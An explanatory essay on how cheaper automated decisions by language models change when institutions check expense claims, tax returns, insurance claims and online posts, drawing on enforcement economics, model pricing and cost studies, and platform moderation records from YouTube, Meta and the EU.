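# How Cheap Automated Decisions Extend Scrutiny, Auditing and Denial

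## Why most cases used to go unchecked

Insurers, tax authorities, banks, employers and online platforms receive far more claims, returns, payments and posts than their staff can read, so they have to choose which ones to check against the rules. A *review* is a check of one case against a rule, by a person or a machine. The *reviewer* is the institution that decides whether to carry out a review and acts on its result, and the *reviewed party* is the person or firm behind the case. When reviews took human time, reviewers skipped most of them. Software that can read and judge a document has made many reviews far cheaper, so reviewers may now check cases they used to let through.

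An employee comes back from a work trip and claims $38 for a taxi, and the accounts department pays without looking at the receipt. There may not be a receipt, because the US tax authority, the IRS, requires no documentary evidence for a business expense under $75 unless it is for lodging. Shoeboxed, a company that scans receipts for small businesses, found that 57% of the receipts its customers sent in were for less than $75.

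The department could check a claim before or after paying it. *Gatekeeping* is a check that the claim must pass before the company pays. An *audit* is a check after payment, and if the claim turns out to be false, the company takes the money back or imposes a penalty. Either way, somebody spends a few minutes on the taxi claim. The pay for those minutes, plus whatever else the reviewer spends to decide that one case, is the *per-decision cost*.

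### When a check pays

Let p be the share of claims that are wrong, d the chance that a check finds the fault in a wrong claim, R the sum recovered when it does, and c the per-decision cost. An average check then brings in p × d × R, and it pays for itself when

p × d × R > c.

Dividing both sides by p × d gives the smallest sum at issue for which a check is worth making, the *break-even stake*:

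break-even stake = c / (p × d).

Suppose that 2% of claims are wrong and a check catches 80% of those, so a thousand checks find 16 faults. These rates and the prices that follow are illustrative. At $5 a check, the thousand cost $5,000, and the department must recover an average of $312.50 per fault to break even, so checking $38 taxi claims would lose money. At one cent a check, the thousand cost $10 and the break-even amount falls to about $0.63, roughly a sixtieth of the taxi fare.

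The break-even stake falls in proportion to the price of a check, which is why a collapse in that price could matter so much. It also falls when p rises. If the department can identify a group of claims of which 20% are wrong, a $5 check breaks even at $31.25, and the taxi claim becomes worth checking.

The rule is crude. It leaves out the cost of what follows when a check finds something, such as writing to the employee, hearing the explanation and collecting the money, which can be far more than the cost of looking. It also leaves out *deterrence*, the change in people's behavior caused by the prospect of being caught, so it undervalues checks that discourage other false claims. And it includes only the reviewer's costs. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, the economist Stigler (1974) complained that enforcement agencies do not fully take into account the costs they impose on the people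 they regulate, including innocent people.

### Sampling, thresholds and complaints

The US government has applied something very close to this rule to its own bills for sixty years. Federal officers certify each payment voucher before the money goes out, and an officer who certifies a wrong payment must repay it personally, which is a strong reason to examine every voucher. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 88-521* (1964) let agencies examine only a sample of vouchers under $100 where "economies will result". It also freed officers who followed the sampling procedure in good faith from liability for the vouchers they had not examined. By 1975 the ceiling was $300, and GAO, the auditing office of Congress, told each department to justify its own limit with a cost-benefit analysis. The U.S. Code's *Audits by agencies* still permits sampling and lets the head of GAO set the ceiling.

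GAO's *Payment Processing* (2003), a letter to the Defense Department's payment service, sets out the test for checking only a sample of vouchers. An agency compares the cost of examining every voucher with the cost of examining a sample plus the expected losses from errors in the vouchers it skips. Because the sampled vouchers are examined either way, the comparison reduces to the break-even rule, which weighs the cost of one check against the loss it would prevent. GAO also asks agencies to identify a "tolerable error rate", the rate at or below which sampling saves money. In the notation above, that rate is c / (d × R), or 6.25% for a $100 voucher, a $5 check and an 80% chance of finding the fault.

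By this arithmetic alone, an agency whose error rate is below the tolerable rate should check nothing. It still checks a sample because it needs to know its error rate, and presumably also because suppliers behave better when somebody might check.

The case behind the 2003 letter shows a further obstacle, which is that staff often run out before checking stops being worth its cost. The payment service wanted to raise the sampling ceiling from $2,500 to $500,000. Its Columbus office handled about 78,000 vouchers a month, worth $7.2 billion, and the rules required it to examine every one of the 55,000 above $2,500. The independent team that reviewed vouchers before payment had the equivalent of six and a half full-time staff and got through about 1,500 a month. Over ten months it found errors on 13.4% of the 15,021 vouchers it reviewed, and overpayments of about $4.8 million. That is roughly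 $320 per voucher reviewed, or more than $70,000 a month for each member of the team, surely many times what they cost. GAO turned the request down, partly because the team had picked vouchers by judgment, so its results could not be projected onto the rest. Still, more checking would probably have recovered more than it cost, and GAO thought the number of available staff was driving the proposed threshold and sample size. Stigler had described the general pattern, in which society gives its enforcement agencies budgets that keep enforcement far below the level they could achieve.

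Other reviewers set a threshold and waived everything below it. The U.S. Code (2018) authorizes the Treasury to let low-value imports in free of duty to avoid expense and inconvenience to the government "disproportionate to the amount of revenue". The limit reached $800 of goods per person per day. The Senate Finance Committee gave the same reason for a bill that expanded the customs service's discretion to waive small duties.

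A third method was to wait for someone to complain. Stigler pointed out that the state leaves people to detect minor offenses against themselves, such as shoplifting, insults and simple trespass, and to carry much of the burden of prosecution, while it takes charge of major assaults. A complaint saves the reviewer the search, and the case is much more likely than average to be bad. If half of all complaints are justified, the $5 check from the earlier example breaks even at $12.50 instead of $312.50. But a fault with no victim, or whose victim never notices, draws no complaint.

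### The economics of rare checks

Economists took up the subject in earnest with Gary Becker, whose essay of 1968 asked how many offenses a society should permit and "how many offenders should go unpunished". Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, the reprinted version, adds up the losses that offenses cause:

L = D(O) + C(q, O) + b × q × f × O.

O is the number of offenses and D is the net harm they do. C is the cost of catching and convicting offenders, which rises with q, the chance of conviction. The last term is the cost of punishment, where f is the punishment per conviction and b converts the offender's loss into society's. For a fine, b is about zero because the offender's loss is someone else's gain. For prison, b is more than one. The aim is to choose the q and f that minimize L. Complete enforcement generally doesn't do this, because raising q costs money.

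An offender who is indifferent to risk cares only about the chance of being caught multiplied by the fine (q × f). In Stigler's example, a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine deters as much as a certain fine of $100. A one-in-a-hundred chance of a $10,000 fine also deters as much, and it takes far less policing. By this reasoning, the cheapest policy is to catch very few offenders and punish them severely. Becker suggested that this saving helps to explain why eighteenth- and nineteenth-century governments in the English-speaking world combined harsh sentences with a low chance of capture.

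Becker also saw reasons why a policy of rare but severe punishment fails. Judges and juries may refuse to convict when the penalty is very severe. Data on seven felonies across US states suggested that offenders responded more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the sentence. In Becker's model, this means that offenders like risk, and the policy then no longer minimizes the loss. Stigler objected that a thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars may as well take five thousand.

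Becker's analysis of police technology applies directly to automated review. He argued that better methods, such as fingerprinting and "computer control", reduce the need for severe punishment but may or may not raise the chance of conviction that is best for society. Cheaper detection makes it less expensive to increase the chance of conviction, which favors increasing it. But it also makes each further offense cheaper to deal with, which weakens the case for preventing that offense. The model does not determine which effect is larger. It describes the best policy for society, and real agencies may act differently.

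Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo carried the idea over to income tax in 1972, in a model that the economist Rablen regards as little more than a special case of Becker's. Sandmo, in *An Evasive Topic*, a later review of the theory, restates it simply. A taxpayer facing a tax rate t hides an amount e of income. If the authority misses it, the taxpayer is better off by t × e. If the authority finds it, the taxpayer pays a penalty rate θ on the hidden amount instead of t, and ends up worse off by (θ − t) × e. With a chance q of detection, even a cautious taxpayer will hide at least a little whenever

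t > q × θ.

If the penalty rate is twice the tax rate, a taxpayer who cares only about expected income should hide income whenever the chance of detection is below one half. Sandmo put realistic audit frequencies well under one in ten. Dhami et al. (2007), in *Why do people pay taxes*, put them at 1% to 3%, with penalties of half to twice the evaded tax on top of the tax itself. On those figures, each pound of tax evaded has an expected return of 91 to 98.5 pence, so nearly everybody should evade, but most people appear not to.

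Sandmo offered several explanations for why people pay their taxes even when audits are rare. They may overestimate their chance of being caught, have a conscience, or fear disgrace. But for many taxpayers, the audit rate understates the chance of being caught. Employers report wages directly to the tax authority, which can compare them with tax returns at almost no cost, so an employee who understates them is virtually certain to be found out. Tax authorities could therefore cheaply check nearly everyone's wages well before modern AI, leaving rare, expensive audits for income that nobody else reports.

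Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) examines how costly checking affects private contracts. One party suffers a random loss that only that party can see, and the insurer must pay to confirm it. The best contract under fixed rules has a deductible, so the insured files a claim only when the loss exceeds a certain size, and the insurer then verifies it and pays. In one worked example, verification uses up a fixed fraction of each payout. Insurance disappears as that fraction approaches one, and when it is zero, the insurer checks every loss and covers it in full. Cheap checks could therefore benefit the party being reviewed, because insurers would cover small losses that were previously not worth verifying.

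Townsend then showed that this result need not hold if the insurer can check at random. A contract in which it verifies only some claims can leave both sides better off than one in which it verifies all claims above the line, because the chance of a check is enough to keep people honest. So when checks get cheaper, a reviewer may still do best by checking only some cases.

### Economy or tolerance

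Besides cost, another reason to leave people alone was to spare them the burden of being examined. Adam Smith, in a passage Sandmo quotes, objected to taxes that need many officers to collect them. He separately objected to "the odious examination of the tax-gatherers", which exposed people to trouble and vexation regardless of what it yielded. On that view, leaving a return unread would have value in itself even if reading it were free.

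How much protection people got from going unchecked depended on the institution's rules. The 1964 voucher law spared the certifying officer but not the supplier, who still owed back any overpayment even if nobody had examined the voucher. The $75 receipt rule waives the receipt but still requires the expense to be real. The customs exemption went further, and the importer of a $50 parcel owed no duty at all. Where an institution checks only a sample, a person is unlikely to be checked but has no right to avoid it, and that advantage can disappear when the reviewer buys better software. To take away the customs exemption, the US government had to change the rules in public. President Trump suspended it for all countries in 2025. In June 2026 the customs agency issued rules making the suspension indefinite, and that August a trade court upheld the president's power to end the exemption, as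 Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, reported. Congress has already abolished the exemption from July 2027.

Thompson Hine's *CBP Issues Interim Final Rules Indefinitely Suspending the De Minimis Exemption* (2026), another law firm's note, says the suspension was meant to stop tariff evasion and deceptive shipping. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Revises Entry Procedures for Low-Value Imports* gives the agency's stated aim as "consistent enforcement" for all low-value shipments. Cheaper checking was not the reason given, so scrutiny can spread because a government wants it to, whether or not checking has become cheaper.

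### Two separate claims

Kotur (2025), who heads a company that makes AI checking tools, makes a strong version of the argument about automation in *Will AI-Powered Checks Spell the End of ‘Compliance Theater?’* Kotur argues that British regulators accept sample checks because full review isn't practical, and that this arrangement will end once full review costs less than sampling. Kotur's example is the mortgage file, where a check that took two or three hours now takes twelve minutes, including eight minutes of a person's time. If so, a lender that used to check one file in ten could check them all in about the same number of hours. The time saving is large, but proportionally much smaller than the fall from $5 to one cent in the illustration above.

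Two claims about cheap checks often appear together. The first is that they widen coverage, so that reviewers look at cases they used to skip. The break-even rule supports this claim, but Becker's model leaves it open, Townsend's random checks show why a reviewer might not check every case, and in the Defense Department's payment office staffing seems to have mattered more than whether a check would pay for itself. The second claim is that wider coverage changes outcomes, with more money recovered, more claims refused, more posts taken down, or people behaving differently because they expect a check. The second claim could be false even where the first is true, because most of the newly checked cases may have nothing wrong with them, or the reviewer may find faults and lack the staff to pursue them, so a count of cases scanned is evidence for the first claim only.

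## What an automated decision costs

In the taxi example, the one cent covers only reading the claim. Software has made reading far cheaper, but it has done much less to lower the cost of most of the steps before and after.

### One claim from start to finish

The department starts by gathering evidence, such as the receipt, the card statement and the dates of the trip. How much work this takes depends on who holds the records. A platform already stores the posts it checks, and employers routinely send wage reports to the tax authority. But the department may have to ask for a receipt that the tax rules never required the employee to keep, which takes time on both sides.

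Software then compares the documents with the expense rules and may raise a *flag*, a mark that the claim looks wrong. Everything after the flag is *follow-up*, in which a person opens the claim and decides whether the fault is real. The software can shorten this work by pointing to the suspicious line, but in Kotur's mortgage example a person still works for eight of the remaining twelve minutes.

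If the fault is real, the department writes to the employee. A model can draft the letter for a cent or two, but a person has to deal with the reply, which may show that the trip was genuine and the date mistyped. Collection is nearly free when the department can deduct the money from the next paycheck, but it can cost more than $38 when the employee has left. A gatekeeping check avoids collection because the department doesn't pay the claim. Cheap automated reading should therefore favor gatekeeping over audits for small sums. An appeal requires human work again, often by someone more senior.

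### The price of machine reading

The research group Epoch AI has measured how fast the reading step is getting cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) took five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, and calculated how the lowest price of reaching a given score changed over three years. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model needed about $0.30 a question to score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

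The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by 66% a quarter, and two years later it falls by 32% a quarter. The slower rate probably applies to expense claims, which don't need frontier ability. Even at that rate, the price falls 4.7-fold each year.

Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten a year. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found that the price of a fixed level of capability fell 71% a year, while the average price that buyers actually paid fell only 17%. Companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale, so buyers get most of the saving by moving to a newer one. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated the quality-adjusted fall at about 52% a year in a September draft and about 40% in a November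 revision. Zhu could not establish any fall in the price of a completed task, since newer models tend to use more text to do the same job. Epoch's measure best fits a reviewer with a fixed task and a fixed standard of accuracy who keeps switching to the cheapest model that meets the standard.

Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. *PremiseCheck* (2026), an October paper on checking peer reviews, gives list prices of $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and $0.75 and $4.50 for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. Suppose a claim file is 20,000 tokens long, or about 15,000 words, and the model writes a 500-token finding. Suppose also that a social media post and the rule it might break total 600 tokens, and the answer takes ten.

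| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Claim file (20,000 in, 500 out) | $0.10 + $0.015 = $0.115 | $0.015 + $0.002 = $0.017 |
| Post and rule (600 in, 10 out) | $0.003 + $0.0003 = $0.0033 | $0.00045 + $0.00005 = $0.0005 |

A taxi claim is much shorter than 15,000 words, so one cent is a high estimate for reading it. The table leaves out the reasoning that some models do before they answer, which providers charge for as output. Three thousand tokens of reasoning would add 9 cents to the cost of reading the file with GPT-5.5.

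Actual bills are in the same range. The 23,652 machine reviews of scientific papers in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cost an average of 5.8 cents each, from about 0.04 cents for the cheapest model to 29 cents for the most expensive. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, paid between 2.7 cents and $7.90 to label a thousand short texts. The lowest prices can mean that the model read very little. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a system that read a paper in full used 122,541 input tokens and cost 41 cents. Another system, which cut the paper down to about 6,500 tokens, cost a cent and could not reliably detect errors.

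### People and models on the same task

*Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025) compared lawyers, legal operations staff and six models on 50 legal invoices, using the verdicts of nine experienced reviewers as the standard. The people took three to five minutes per invoice, at an average cost of $4.27, close to the $5 in the running example. The models cost between a fraction of a cent and about 13 cents per invoice. The best model correctly approved or disputed 92% of invoices, while no human group did better than 72%. The authors work for Onit, which sells software for managing legal bills, and some of the invoices were synthetic. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a quick human check as the truth.

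*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared professional reviewers with AI models at spotting subjects such as drugs, war or children's content in 1,500 social media videos, so that advertisers could avoid them. The reviewers did better, scoring 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines *precision* (the share of flagged videos that were flagged correctly) with the share of relevant videos found. They cost $974, or 65 cents a video. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of the cheapest models, scored 0.91 and cost $28, or under two cents a video.

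The precision and recall behind that seemingly small gap imply that the model wrongly flagged about 17% of the harmless videos, while people wrongly flagged about 2%. The authors work for Zefr, which sells this kind of screening, so they had no obvious reason to make the machines look bad. Newer models would presumably do better.

Insurance claims are harder. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six recent models on 3,780 car, property and health claims, asking whether each was payable and for how much. The models got the payment decision right in 74% to 80% of cases, and both the decision and the amount right in 48% to 73%. Four claims experts got 97% of the decisions right on a sample of about a tenth of the case families.

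The models got up to 95.5% of individual judgments right, such as whether the policyholder had disclosed an illness. But each claim involved about 23 such judgments. If errors were independent, 95.5% accuracy would leave about 35% of claims with no error, which is close to the 37% in which the best model got every judgment right. The experts were no more accurate on single judgments, but their mistakes clustered in a few claims, so they got every judgment right in 92% of claims. A language model wrote the test files, which may make them tidier than real ones.

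In both studies that measured cost, the cheapest models cost less than a thirtieth as much as people, though the most expensive model in the video study cost nearly half as much as people. Accuracy also varied widely from task to task, and a reviewer can't infer it from a score on somebody else's task.

### Adding the human check

Suppose software reads all thousand expense claims at one cent each, and people check only the flagged ones, at $5 each, and always reach the right answer. As before, 20 claims are wrong and the software catches 16 of them. It also flags 2% of the 980 good claims by mistake, which adds 19.6 *false positives*, for a total of 35.6 flags. The reading costs $10 and the human checks cost $178, so the department spends $188 to find 16 wrong claims and breaks even if catching each one saves $11.75. If the reading were free, the break-even saving would be about $11.13.

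The general rule, where h is the cost of a human check, is

break-even stake = c / (p × d) + h / precision.

Cheaper models reduce the first term, which is already only $0.63. Of the cases flagged, 45% are real faults, so the department pays for more than two human checks for each real fault it finds.

| Case | Claims flagged per 1,000 | Break-even stake |
|---|---|---|
| People check every claim, no software | – | $312.50 |
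| Software flags, people confirm | 35.6 | $11.75 |
| Same, but the software never flags a good claim | 16 | $5.63 |
| Same, but it flags 17% of good claims | 182.6 | $57.69 |
| Same, with 2% false positives, but only 0.5% of claims are wrong | 23.9 | $32.38 |
| Software flags, people confirm, and each fault costs $20 more to pursue | 35.6 | $31.75 |
| Software acts alone | 35.6 | $0.63 |

Even when a person confirms every flag, automation lowers the break-even stake from far above the $38 taxi claim to well below it. But the break-even stake can't fall below $5 while it costs $5 for a person to confirm each fault, however cheap or accurate the software becomes. At the false-positive rate from the video study, the taxi claim is again not worth checking. It is also not worth checking if notice, collection and appeals cost more than about $26 per fault, since each dollar of those costs raises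 the break-even stake by a dollar.

The row with 0.5% of claims wrong may be the most realistic for cases that reviewers used to skip. If reviewers skipped those cases partly because they expected to find little wrong, precision will be lower there than in the cases they already checked. The table also assumes that the department can hire as many checkers as it needs, but many tax authorities cannot.

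Where the law allows it, a reviewer can avoid these costs by acting on flags without confirming them. In the example, the department would then refuse 16 bad claims and 19.6 good ones. If each claim were for $38, it would save $608 on the bad claims and $745 on the good ones, but its accounts would show only the total saving of $1,353. An employer would soon hear about the mistakes from its staff. An insurer or a platform dealing with strangers might not, and each wrongly refused claim that nobody contested would look like a correct refusal.

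Content moderation firms already pay for human review only when it is worth the cost. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, a study involving several Zefr employees, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate the chance that another model had judged a post correctly, and sent cases below a cutoff to a person. They set the cost of a human review at about 0.64 of the cost of an uncaught error, and the best cutoff was close to one half, so a decision with an estimated 60% chance of being right would usually go out unchecked. They based the cost of an error on the customers the business would lose, which leaves out any harm to the person who made the post, an omission Stigler also criticized in enforcement agencies.

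### Is verification the scarce input?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make a similar argument about the whole economy. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, with the cost of having a person verify the result, which depends on human time and experience. The dangerous tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, and their number grows as automation gets cheaper. Useful output then depends on how much people can check. Firms still have an incentive to use unverified work, because they keep the gain while others bear part of the harm. They argue that having AI verify AI makes matters worse, because the checker shares the blind spots of the system it checks and creates false confidence.

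The argument is theoretical, but much of it fits the expense claims. Human checks account for $178 of the $188 spent, or 95%. The department gains by refusing claims without a check, and employees with valid claims bear the loss.

Catalini and colleagues' argument fits less well where a flag is easy to confirm, because they are mainly worried about long pieces of work by autonomous systems, which a person might need hours to verify. A flag on an invoice points to a specific line, and a person can confirm a duplicate charge in seconds. Deciding whether a policy covers an illness takes much longer, and all six models in *InsClaimBench* made the most payment errors on medical claims. Verification will therefore likely stay expensive for disputes about judgment and become cheap for disputes about facts already on file.

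The warning about machines checking machines also seems too strong for this kind of work. Ibrahim and Zaki used a very cheap model's answers when its confidence was high and sent the remaining cases to a stronger model. With Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as the second model, the pair was almost exactly as accurate as Gemini alone, at 56% of the cost. With the weaker Gemma 4 31B, the pair did slightly better than Gemma alone because the two models made different mistakes. If a second model removed nine in ten of the false flags in the expense example and kept all the true ones, the break-even stake would fall from $11.75 to about $6.26.

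The same experiment also produced the failure that Catalini and colleagues predict. On a test of recognizing empathy in conversations, the cheap model was at least 90% confident on 78% of the items but right on only 38% of those, so most of its errors would never have reached the second model.

A second opinion can also be informative without being decisive. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, six models rated the same 150 papers, and the correlations between their rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. Four models each rated at least 80% of the papers a weak accept or better, while the other two each rated at most 17% that highly. If insurers' models differ as much, a claimant's chances could depend heavily on which one the insurer bought.

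### Fixed costs and data

The break-even rule leaves out the cost of finding out how good the software is. In the example, the software misses four bad claims in every thousand, but the department won't know whether it catches 80% of bad claims or 40% unless people also check some of the claims it passed.

To estimate a false-positive rate of 2% to within a percentage point, the department needs about 750 good claims that people have checked. At $5 each, that costs $3,750. A firm with a thousand claims a year would pay $3.75 a claim for this test, hundreds of times the price of an automated reading. An insurer with a million claims would pay less than half a cent. Measuring the share of bad claims caught costs more, because people would have to check a thousand claims to find 20 bad ones. Ibrahim and Zaki recommend a separate test for each kind of judgment, since a model's reliability on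 one did little to predict its reliability on another. A reviewer that switches models to benefit from falling prices has to repeat the tests each time.

Large reviewers also have more past cases to learn from. Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, used millions of past warranty claims, an archive a new insurer would not have, to adapt a model that suggests repairs to the adjuster. They ran it locally so the records did not have to go to an outside company.

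Training on a reviewer's own cases can help a lot. In 2023, Ziems and colleagues compared general language models with older, smaller classifiers trained for each task, and the trained classifiers generally did as well or better. Ibrahim and Zaki repeated much of that comparison with 2026 models, and the best general model still did worse than the trained classifier on 9 of 17 tasks.

Small firms can offset some of this advantage by renting the same general model as large firms and paying by the token. They may not need an expensive model, since *GMP* (2026), a content moderation benchmark, found that mid-sized models performed almost as well as the leading ones at a much lower cost. Software vendors can also spread the cost of testing over many customers. Small reviewers will therefore probably get cheap review later than large ones, and mostly from vendors, whose reported error rates will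 be expensive for them to check.

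## Checking every item instead of a sample

Few reviewers have as many cases as the big online platforms. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that hundreds of billions of pieces of content were produced on Facebook and Instagram in three months. Meta waits for users to report bad posts, pays people to read a sample, and runs software over everything as it arrives. For some kinds of content, the software finds nearly all the bad posts. In 2025 the company removed over 159 million scam ads, 92% of them before anyone had reported them.

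Full coverage is expensive at this scale even when each check costs almost nothing. Checking 200 billion items, the low end of "hundreds of billions", would cost $130 billion a quarter at 65 cents each, the price of a professional reviewer in the video study by Levi and colleagues. That is more than twice Meta's quarterly revenue. GPT-5.4-mini, at a twentieth of a cent per post, would cost $100 million, and GPT-5.5 about $660 million. Meta runs its own models and presumably pays much less than these list prices. Still, it makes sense to run the cheapest check on everything and save the expensive ones for what remains, so platforms match files against known ones, then apply classifiers, then language models, and finally people.

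### Matching against known files

A matching system reduces each file to a *fingerprint*, a short code that stays much the same when someone crops or compresses the file, and compares it with the fingerprints of files on a list. Each check costs very little because the software doesn't judge what the file means, and matching works well against material that people share repeatedly. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), its apps sent over 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the US clearinghouse in the last quarter of 2025. Over 2 million concerned photos and videos of abuse, which matching can find if the file has circulated before. Over 660,000 concerned inappropriate interactions with children, where a new conversation has no earlier copy to match.

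Matching also fails when it finds the right file but the rule allows the use. A critic may quote a song lawfully, or the copyright may have expired or belong to somebody else. This matters for YouTube's Content ID, which checks uploaded videos against recordings that rights holders supply, because the rights holder decides in advance whether YouTube should block a matching video, track it, or pay the rights holder its advertising revenue.

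According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, the number of claims rose 14% in a year, and Content ID accounted for 99.48% of all copyright actions on the site. Those claims came from 4,454 rights holders, while 295,531 filed removal requests through a web form. Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* put the cost of developing and running the company's copyright tools at hundreds of millions of dollars, which comes to cents per claim. In over 90% of cases the rights holder let the video stay up and took the advertising money, though few of those videos would have been worth paying a lawyer to pursue.

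| Content ID in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Claims | 2,502,941,368 |
| Claims that uploaders disputed | 12,840,608 (0.51%) |
| Disputes that uploaders won | about 8.7 million (67%) |
| Claims that reached the point where the rights holder must sue or give up | 10,698 |
| Lawsuits | fewer than 107 |

The second row could mean that 99.5% of claims were right, or that uploaders with a good case didn't bother to dispute them. Pixel Envy's *YouTube’s Content ID Discourages Fair Use and Controls What We See Online* quotes the digital rights group EFF, which argued that creators depend so heavily on YouTube that they avoid anything that might endanger their accounts. They give up the advertising money, or cut lawful material until the filter lets the video through.

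The outcome of a dispute doesn't reliably show whether the claim was valid. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that the claimant has 30 days to release the claim, uphold it or ask for the video's removal, and that the claim expires if the claimant doesn't answer. So the party that made the claim is the first to judge whether it was right. Google's summary for late 2023 attributed uploaders' wins to claimants who released the claim or missed the deadline. Some of those claims were surely wrong, but a rights holder with a valid claim to a few cents also has little reason to spend a minute defending it.

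Uploaders contested 9.9% of removals requested through the web form, about nineteen times the rate for Content ID claims. Part of the gap may reflect worse claims, since YouTube judged more than 6% of web form requests to be likely false assertions of ownership. But uploaders also have more reason to contest a web form request, because it takes the video down, while a Content ID claim usually takes only the video's advertising revenue.

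In *Out of Tune*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert tested YouTube's Content ID by uploading several thousand videos in private mode and recording which ones drew claims. The system made a claim on 45% of the uploads that should have drawn none, and missed 45% of those it should have caught. The researchers thought the matching technology was advanced. They blamed "copyright trolls" for the false claims, and YouTube's rules on who may use the system for enforcement that favored the major labels.

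The share of all claims that are wrong is probably well below 45%, because most music on YouTube probably does belong to someone. If 5% of uploads with music should draw no claim, then out of every thousand uploads with music, Content ID would wrongly claim about 23 and rightly claim about 523, so about 4% of its claims would be wrong. That would be roughly 100 million false claims a year, about twelve times the 8.7 million disputes that uploaders won. The 5% is a guess, but the low dispute rate is clearly compatible with a great many errors.

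### Classifiers and language models

A *classifier* is a model that learns from examples people have labeled, such as posts marked as bullying or harmless. It scores each new post, and the platform acts when the score passes a threshold. It can therefore catch posts that nobody has seen before. But it learns whatever patterns the labels contain, so it may mistake a slur quoted in a complaint for an attack. When the platform rewrites a rule, people have to label new examples. Raising the threshold spares more harmless posts but also lets more bad ones through. Because nearly all posts are harmless, wrongly flagging even a small share of them can produce more false flags than true ones.

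Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) gave a rare estimate of mistaken removals. In December 2024 the company was removing millions of items a day, and it thought one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes, excluding its actions against large spam attacks. Even at two million removals a day and one mistake in ten, that would be 200,000 wrongful removals a day.

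By the third quarter of 2025, Meta was publishing its precision, the share of its removals that were correct, which was over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram. It also said that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. Both statements can be true, but they give very different impressions. For 200 billion items, 0.1% would be 200 million wrong removals. That is a ceiling, and the true number may be far lower, but the percentage would look small either way. The share of removals that were wrong matters more to a person whose post has disappeared.

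Language models can apply a written policy to a post, so a platform can in principle change what the system enforces by editing the policy. The models also take in more context. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that the company's new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the old ones covered about 80 languages. In early tests, it says, the new systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes. One system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught. Meta chose these examples and didn't publish the test sets.

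Meta also uses language models to take posts out of its reviewers' queues when the model is very confident that nothing is wrong. Reviewers therefore see fewer cases, and a person may never read a post that a user reported. People still make the final decision when someone appeals the loss of an account, and they decide when to inform the police.

Language models fail when applying a rule requires facts outside the post, such as whether the speaker owns the photograph or whether a joke is between friends. A single system that checks everything can also go wrong everywhere at once, whereas human reviewers make many mistakes but don't all start making the same one at the same time. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for what the company called a very brief period.

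The results so far are modest. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put precision in the first half of 2026 at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. The *prevalence* of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, roughly the share of what users see that breaks the rule, fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credited language models with closing gaps in enforcement.

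Some of that fall may come from how prevalence is measured. Platforms that screen everything still need a sample to find out what the screening missed, and the result depends on who labels the sample. Nudity on Instagram appeared to rise in late 2025 because Meta had changed how it trained its reviewers. In March 2026 Meta announced that AI would help measure prevalence starting with its next reports, and those reports showed the fall on Facebook.

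### What the public record counts

Much of the evidence on moderation comes from the platforms' own reports. The European Union has tried to create a more uniform source through its Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to tell users why they removed or restricted something and to send a copy of each explanation to a public database. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* lets people search and download these "statements of reasons" in almost real time. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) called the arrangement "automated transparency".

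The database holds billions of statements, and about 60 platforms filed 99.97% of them, according to the dashboard *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly*. Google Shopping files hundreds of millions a month when it delists products, so the total is mostly a record of shop listings and provides little information about speech. Platforms also record whether they used automation, but an automated share for the whole database would mainly describe how Google handles product listings. The share would be informative only if calculated for one platform and one kind of rule.

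The database also can't show how much a platform checks, because posts that software scans and leaves alone produce no statement, and they far outnumber the posts it acts on. Platforms write the entries themselves. In early 2026 they published their first periodic reports in a common format set by the European Commission. The format uses the same categories as the database, so outsiders can check the reports against it.

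The number of reversed decisions is the most informative figure. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) counted almost 50 million decisions that platforms had reversed in two years. That is a small fraction of the billions on file, but as with YouTube's disputes, nobody knows how many wrong decisions went unchallenged.

### Meta gives up some of its coverage

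In January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop using software to look for less severe violations, as it had done for years, and would again rely more on people reporting them. It kept its automated searches for illegal content and high-severity violations.

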